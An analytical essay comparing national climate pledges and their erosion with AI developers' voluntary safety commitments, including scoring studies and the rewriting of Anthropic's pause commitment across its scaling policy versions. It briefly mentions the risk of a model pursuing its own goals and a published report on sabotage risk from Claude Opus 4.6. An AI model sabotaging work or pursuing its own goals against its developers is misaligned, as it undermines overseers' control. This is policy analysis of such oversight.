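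Benveniste and colleagues found a pattern that suggests real treaties have this problem. They attribute the binding targets on matters such as nuclear safety and hazardous shipments to the strong consensus that already existed. Where agreement was weak, as with biodiversity, the treaties tended to contain only vague statements. States seem to accept binding targets when the goals are less ambitious. Among goals accompanied by binding technical targets, 43 per cent received the highest rating for precision and 21 per cent the highest for ambition, compared with 17 and 52 per cent of goals without such targets.

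Ozone depletion and climate change also differ in difficulty, since a limited number of chemical companies made CFCs, while nearly every household and business uses fossil fuels. The success of the Montreal Protocol shows that states can carry out a demanding common rule, but not that the same rule would have succeeded for carbon dioxide, or that pledges would have failed for CFCs. A fair comparison would need problems of similar difficulty that governments handled by different methods. The two sulphur protocols addressed nearly the same problem, but both used agreed rules, so comparing them cannot show what pledges would have achieved.

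### How many parties submitted new NDCs

The NDCs for 2035 were due in February 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025), 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline, and only 64 parties had submitted or announced their NDCs by September. By then, 13 countries, which produce less than 1 per cent of world emissions, had updated their targets for 2030.

Most parties eventually submitted. The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026) reports that the UN climate secretariat counted 127 new NDCs by 31 August 2026, representing 154 parties because the European Union and its members submit jointly. Participation is still wide, as the case for pledges would predict, but a year and a half after the deadline dozens of parties had submitted nothing new.

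The United States' withdrawal, which took effect in January 2026, had the largest consequences. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges, policies and climate goals each year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. According to Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026), the latest edition estimates that American policy decisions under President Trump have added about 0.9 billion tonnes to projected world emissions in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035.

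### The gap between pledges and the goal

World emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. The next table shows how far they would fall from that level if countries carried out their NDCs in full, and how far they would have to fall to meet two temperature limits. The figures come from UNEP's summary of its October 2026 report, as reproduced in Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

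| Cut from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| NDCs carried out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Scenario that keeps warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Scenario with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

In the most demanding scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP no longer considers it possible to stay at or very near 1.5°C throughout. The ranges around the central figures are wide. For the 2°C limit, the cut needed by 2035 ranges from 9 to 51 per cent, and the pledges only just reach the low end of that range.

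Even if countries also meet the conditional parts of their NDCs, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes too high for the 2°C scenario and 16 billion too high for the scenario with the smallest overshoot. The second gap would have been 25 billion under the 1.5°C scenario that UNEP used a year earlier. UNEP had a good reason to replace that scenario, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020, but the change reduced the gap by 9 billion tonnes without any country promising more.

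The climate secretariat also expects only a small cut in emissions. The Tribune reports its estimate that 2035 emissions will be 6 per cent below 2019 levels under the NDCs, or 9 per cent below if the conditional parts are included. The secretariat and UNEP use different base years, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### The gap between policies and pledges

A country can also fail to adopt the policies that its own pledge requires. This is the gap that matters for erosion, and it has been much smaller than the gap between pledges and the goal. Benveniste and colleagues cite UNEP's 2023 figures, which start from projected emissions of 66 billion tonnes in 2030 under the policies of 2010. Later policies were on course to cut this by 10 billion tonnes, which is 1 to 4 billion less than the 11 to 14 billion that the NDCs promised. Meeting the 1.5°C goal would have required cutting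 19 to 22 billion tonnes more than the NDCs promised.

UNEP's warming projections show the same difference. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and Último Segundo gives those for 2026.

| Projected warming this century | Current policies | NDCs carried out in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 report | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 report | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 report | 2.8°C | 2.6–2.7°C |

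The gap between policies and NDCs shrank in 2026 because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge, not because policies improved. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that after the withdrawal, UNEP replaced the pledge in its calculations with projections based on current American policies. A country that abandons its pledge no longer counts as missing it, and the American pledge was the largest without policies behind it. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) attributes the worse projection for full implementation to the same change and to revised data on past emissions.

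UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the apparent improvement in 2025 to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. It concluded that the new NDCs had hardly changed the outlook.

In a thread on the 2026 report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) says that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their NDCs, and that those on track have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver. This suggests that the problem MacKay and colleagues saw in China's Copenhagen pledge, a promise to do what was going to happen anyway, is common among countries on track to meet their NDCs.

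A separate assessment, *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) by the research group Climate Action Tracker, reaches similar results. It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. Where a target is weaker than the country's expected emissions, the researchers use the expected emissions, so such a target does not raise the projection. They judge that overall progress has stalled for five years and that the 2035 round of targets did not meaningfully improve it. If governments also kept their long-term promises, mostly to reach net zero emissions around the middle of the century, when today's leaders will have left office, warming would be 2.1°C.

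Supporters of pledges can point to progress over a longer period. *World still headed for 2.5C of warming despite new climate pledges* (Anews, 2025) reports that UNEP projected warming of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. World emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and might have done so under a different agreement. There was progress under pledging, but how much of it pledging caused is unclear.

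### The Antalya conference

Governments had an opportunity to respond together to the new figures at the annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that the conference ended without an overall political decision, for the first time since Copenhagen in 2009. The European Union, Britain, Norway and several small island states rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit mention of phasing out fossil fuels. The United States did not attend.

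At COP31 in Antalya, the states that wanted more action blocked the text. Governments had already agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, and that commitment would stand even if Antalya produced no agreement. The European Union said the draft risked weakening earlier promises and failed to address the gap in implementation, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. As in van Elteren and Kleshnina's model of consensus, what a party could reject without ending up worse off depended on the value of the existing arrangement.

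Other governments used the same power in the opposite direction. The Indian think tank CSE says in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) that negotiations on a work programme for cutting emissions ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected. Most of the conference is better described as deadlock than as the sign of growing fragmentation CSE sees in it, since the parties remained within the same treaties and adopted 46 decisions there, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*.

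The year before the Antalya summit, governments agreed to triple finance for adapting to climate change by 2035. At Antalya they could not agree on the amount to be tripled or on how to track progress, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). If a year's finance were $30 billion by one count and $40 billion by another, tripling it would mean $90 billion or $120 billion, and a donor could later choose the lower figure.

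## Studies that score AI developers against their commitments

Outsiders cannot check an AI developer's safety promises against a single figure, as they can check a country's climate pledge against its emissions, because most of the relevant work happens inside the company. Researchers have therefore scored developers by searching their published documents for answers to a list of questions. Two detailed studies of this kind cover promises that companies made to the White House starting in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

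### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them, which the industry calls red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated sound and images identifiable, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and help with problems such as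 climate change and cancer. The commitments took effect immediately, had no deadline, and were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

All 16 companies accepted nearly the same text, but it set no common level of effort. For example, each company could decide for itself how much red-teaming was enough. The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any then released. A company whose later models never surpassed GPT-4 and its mid-2023 rivals would have had no obligations under it. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

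*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text of the Seoul commitments in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories, nine of which had also made the White House commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable, how it had chosen them, and how it would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

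The strictness of this last promise varies by company, because each set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Suppose a test shows that a model raises an amateur hacker's chance of breaking into a company network from 10 to 25 per cent. A developer whose threshold is a doubling would have to act, while one whose threshold is a tripling could release the model as it is, and both would have kept the promise. In this respect, the Seoul text resembles the Paris Agreement's rules on NDCs.

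According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. This was a first step towards a common rule, but the companies' deadline did not depend on that work.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The table shows what the 20 signatories had published shortly after the deadline, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

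| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework on severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) | Magic |
| Related document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Neither | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, but the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors technology companies, found that only six had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it gave six companies an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the same results as six companies that complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short. The last six are probably the original signatories in the table's lower two rows.

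Nvidia published a framework later in 2025, and xAI replaced its draft with a final version that August. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that six signatories still had no framework in early 2026: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They were then about a year late.

The promise made at Seoul clearly didn't lead every company to do something new. The first frontier AI safety policies date from September 2023, eight months before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having already published theirs, and 13 other companies as having announced that they would do so by February 2025. Seven of those 13 had published by the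 time of METR's first list. Some of the seven might have published anyway, but this is still reasonable evidence that a public promise with a date can prompt action.

The evidence on participation is mixed. The Seoul commitments attracted companies from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and France that had not signed the White House text. But none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework by early 2026.

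### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the original text. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, giving 480 answers each. Their answers matched in 75.6 per cent of cases, and they settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two people answering by coin flip would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time, so a good deal depended on judgement.

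The average company scored 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it signed a year after the first group and had less than six months before scoring closed. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score | Companies that scored zero |
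|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI-generated sound and images identifiable | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Report capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Study risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

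The last row has two sets of figures because Wang and colleagues score Palantir inconsistently on protecting model weights. They list it among the companies that scored zero, but give it full marks in their detailed table. The commitment ranks last with either set of figures.

The score at the top of the table is too high, because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks even though they had nothing to label. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9 per cent, which is still the highest score for any commitment. Many of these eight follow an existing industry standard. Every company also reports what its models can do, which is information customers want anyway. Almost no company earned the point on several harder questions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every type of risk listed in the commitments, and only they shared non-public information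 with the government, under agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology.

#### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring closed, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap. They suggest that the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's business.

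Their figures support this. Six of the first seven companies to sign belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and averaged 74.4 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the average for companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early made little difference in itself. The 1985 sulphur protocol likewise attracted mostly countries that were already willing.

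#### What a missing document means

Wang and colleagues gave a company no point if they found no public evidence that it had kept a promise. But only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company with a low score could have done the work without disclosing it.

How likely a company is to have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it depends on the promise. A company may protect its weights well and say little about it, to avoid helping thieves. Complete silence is probably unnecessary, since at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each of the three questions about weights. But a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws can hardly work in secret, so if eight companies gave no sign of one that covered their AI systems, they probably didn't have one.

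Scores can also be too high. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. All 16 companies received a point for belonging to a consortium run by a US government agency, whether or not they shared anything there.

Some companies also assessed themselves, and the loose wording of the commitments let them claim success on a convenient reading. Meta claimed to have kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, while Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its programme for reporting flaws, but it is unclear whether that programme covers AI systems. The original text does not clearly rule out either company's claim.

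Even an accurate score would not show that the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023, and some may have promised what they were already doing.

Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, regular public progress reports, and commitments that suit each company's role in the industry. A promise to protect model weights means little for a company that develops no models. If commitments varied by role, with one set for model developers and another for platforms that distribute their output, a general rule would determine which commitments applied to each company. Tailoring them to individual companies would be closer to the Kyoto targets, which were negotiated separately.

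### Scores for the frontier safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn mainly from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Frameworks could earn from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and the wording "we will" earned more than "we may consider". The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks; analysing them and deciding how much risk is acceptable; reducing them; and governance, including who makes decisions and who checks them.

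Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The final column of the table combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

| | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
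| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

A company that copied the strongest passage on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Suppose one framework scores 90 per cent on outside audits and nothing on internal ones, and another scores nothing on outside audits and 50 per cent on internal ones. The first averages 45 per cent and the second 25, but a company that copied the first on outside audits and the second on internal ones would average 70. The result weakens the excuse that stronger promises are impractical, since each has already been made by at least one company.

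The 54 per cent figure is still optimistic for the leading developers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier. G42, for example, leads on outside audits. Such a company can more easily make strong promises if it is unlikely to build a model dangerous enough to test them. Choosing the highest of 12 scores also tends to select scores that were too generous.

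The gap was largest in governance, where companies could copy long-established practices from banks and airlines, such as risk officers and internal audits. Seven of the 12 frameworks had nothing on internal audits. The low combined score for analysing risks may have a different cause, since nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of advanced AI.

#### Thresholds and pauses

The frameworks explain fairly clearly how companies decide whether to release a model, and ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent on this. But every company scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. The companies had agreed at Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, so those with frameworks this vague met the deadline but delivered little of what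 they had promised.

A similar gap appears in the Seoul promise to stop if the risks are too high. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss a pause, and usually leave the final decision to the company's leaders. This is a form of erosion, because companies made a firm promise in 2024 and later presented it as an option. The finding does not show that any company released a model it should have held back.

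Some companies also tie their safeguards to what their competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from the obligation to act. Google DeepMind compares dangerous capabilities with those of widely available models. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, though it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In the example with four developers, conditions like these allowed one company's defection to spread. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that the alternative, fixed thresholds, could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

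#### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done. In the Stelling study, a company that is careful in practice but writes little will score badly, while one that makes detailed promises can score well even if it follows through poorly. xAI's framework commits it to sharing evaluation results, yet the company released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. According to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), the independent experts who write the International AI Safety Report found that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed and is difficult for outsiders to verify.

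### How far the scores depend on the scorer

Eight companies appear in both studies, and their scores differ greatly in level but much less in order.

| | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

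The two studies rank the companies in a similar order, which suggests that they measure a real difference among the companies. Part of that difference may be how willing each company is to publish, since both studies rely on public documents.

How high the scores are depends mostly on the standards the researchers chose. Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting what they considered a minimum. Stelling and colleagues expected low scores because they measured a young industry against practices that other industries had developed over decades. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence used a third standard, 42 good practices recommended by the British government, and found that the best company met 82 per cent of them. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore does not mean that it kept about a third of its promises.

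Even the ranking of developers can change with the scoring method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit about how a catastrophe could happen. They note that AI Lab Watch, another scoring project that also considers research and other evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The White House study weights its 30 questions equally, so public reporting, with seven questions, counts for more than rewards for reporting flaws, with two. If the study weighted the eight commitments equally instead, the average score would fall from 53 to 49 per cent and Microsoft would overtake Google.

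The people who wrote the framework criteria also had a stake in them, because they derived the criteria from a risk management scheme that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the scoring study, published with colleagues in 2025. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42's scores are too high.

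### Low scores and erosion

A company that scores 18 per cent may have promised little from the start. To show that its commitment has weakened, researchers need an earlier score on the same test or an earlier text of the commitment. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their results show where evidence of performance is missing but not whether companies did more in 2023 than in 2024.

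The framework study provides a little evidence of change over time, because Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. The revisions lowered both companies' scores on several criteria. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach but requires them to explain the change publicly, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy, with an extensive explanation, in February 2026. That was too late for the new version to be scored, so Anthropic's 34 per cent applies to a version no longer in force.

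A repeated index would measure erosion better, provided that its questions and sources stay the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 37 indicators, whereas an earlier edition that Stelling and colleagues cite had 33, so a company's grade could change between editions because the questions changed. Its sources can change too. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), four of the nine companies in the 2026 edition did not answer the institute's survey, and the reviewers had to grade them mainly on public information.

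## The documents: how AI developers rewrote their safety commitments

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published nine versions of its frontier safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026 and logged the changes, so readers can compare the texts. Its commitment to pause changed the most.

### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. The more dangerous a model's capabilities, the stricter the safeguards it needed against misuse and theft. Anthropic classified its existing models as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse.

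In version 1.0, effective 19 September 2023, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic wrote that if another company's model posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy made one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees some of the company's decisions. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

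Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024, thirteen months after the first version. The company still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But it had broadened the emergency exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison for the research organisation GovAI. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might now lower its own.

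Anthropic also relaxed its schedule. Version 1.0 required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its latest tests had finished three days late and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In 2023 it had also promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. By 2025 it had set some of the higher thresholds, but in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined.

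Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It no longer required Anthropic to protect its model weights from sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

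Holden Karnofsky works on the policy at Anthropic and led its later rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says that people had disagreed about what the standard required, and that stopping sophisticated insiders was unrealistic in the time available. His account makes the change understandable, but the company still relaxed a requirement just as it came due, which is a clear case of revision without consent.

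### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections in any case. Stronger measures, such as security against well-resourced attackers, are now recommendations for the industry, and the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

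| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | When it cannot meet the safeguards for a model's level | When a model in training needs ASL-3 security that is not yet in place | When it has a highly capable model without adequate safeguards, and either has a clear lead or knows that all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
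| If a competitor lacks safeguards | No change, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own | No duty to delay unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
| External checks | No regular external review | A yearly review of whether it followed its procedures | The yearly review, plus external review of some risk reports |

A "highly capable" model is one that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The two conditions for delaying such a model do not cover the situation that worries Anthropic, in which it has close competitors and at least one of them is careless. As with X in the earlier four-developer example, one defection is enough to release Anthropic from its second condition.

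Williams and Freund observe that the new version also reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. This matters when information is poor. If Anthropic has three close competitors and a 70 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it will have strong evidence about all three only 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The duty to match them will therefore usually not apply, even if all three have strong safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

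The company also raised a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher required an "affirmative case", a document explaining how the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold, kept only a higher one, and dropped the affirmative case requirement. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had separately promised, so the public still had information about this model.

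### Anthropic's reasons

The new policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

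Anthropic weakened its pledge because of what it expected competitors to do, before any competitor's actions had released it from the promise. In the new policy, the company says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The old policy had a clause for that situation, which Anthropic could have used if a competitor had crossed a threshold without safeguards, but the company rewrote the policy in advance.

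In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons: ambiguous test results, slow government action, and safeguards that one company may be unable to provide alone. Its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Longer studies help little because more powerful models appear before the results do. On safeguards, the announcement cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

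Karnofsky gives competition less weight. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and pushed for this revision for about a year. He says the revision is mainly meant to correct design flaws and that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the official explanation.

Karnofsky's main example is ASL-4. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Protecting the weights from state-backed attackers by then would have meant either pausing development, potentially for years, or putting so much effort into security that progress slowed just as much. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause would probably have been counterproductive, because the evidence of danger was too unclear to persuade anyone else.

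He also says the old policy distorted the company's judgement of its own models. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But outsiders cannot easily check this, and the pressure is a reason to distrust any promise that becomes burdensome only when the company itself announces bad news.

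Karnofsky's account fits quite well with the mechanism in which credit for a promise comes now and the burden of keeping it comes later. Anthropic made the promise when ASL-4 was distant and dropped it as the burden came closer. The fit is imperfect because a government can leave the burden to its successor, whereas Anthropic had to do the work ASL-3 required itself, and did. Karnofsky credits the policy with making some of the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes it would not have happened without something very much like the policy.

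### Was the pause ever binding?

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He points out that METR had recommended an escape clause in 2023, and that Anthropic could always revise its policy. But he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the website LessWrong, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argues that readers expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the commitment to pause. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

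The original text gives more support to the critics. It included a procedure for amendments, but Anthropic said it expected most of them to be "incremental", and the emergency exception was much narrower than the clause METR had suggested. People who know that a promise can be amended have not been warned that its central part is likely to disappear. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accordingly treats the change mainly as a question of trust.

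Williams and Freund defend the revision as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when it became inconvenient, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third because they already thought the company was unlikely to pause. If there was a fair chance that it would have paused, the case for dropping the promise is weaker. They say that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act, which a published report will not do to the same extent.

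### What the revisions added

Version 3.0 also introduced duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic must explain why it considers the remaining risks justified, and say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Under the previous version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards on similar grounds by changing the policy, and only the board had to approve the change, after consulting the trust.

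The company must also publish a roadmap of safety goals. These are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will publicly grade its own progress. By 2 April 2026 it had met two of the goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious security projects, which is easier than completing them. The company replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Company insiders help decide whether a report meets either condition, which limits the value of the safeguard. Version 3.2, effective 29 April, strengthened the safeguard by giving the trust the power to request a review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.4, dated 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors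 do.

These additions make it easier to find out what Anthropic is doing, but its future actions are harder to predict without the pause commitment. Better reporting only partly replaces a promise to stop, because a company can accurately report a serious risk and still carry on.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Three other developers had tied their safeguards to competitors' actions before version 3.0 appeared. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. In the same month, Meta limited its commitments to catastrophes that its model would "uniquely" enable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must then announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards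 stricter than the other developer's, so a single careless competitor cannot free it from all of its obligations.

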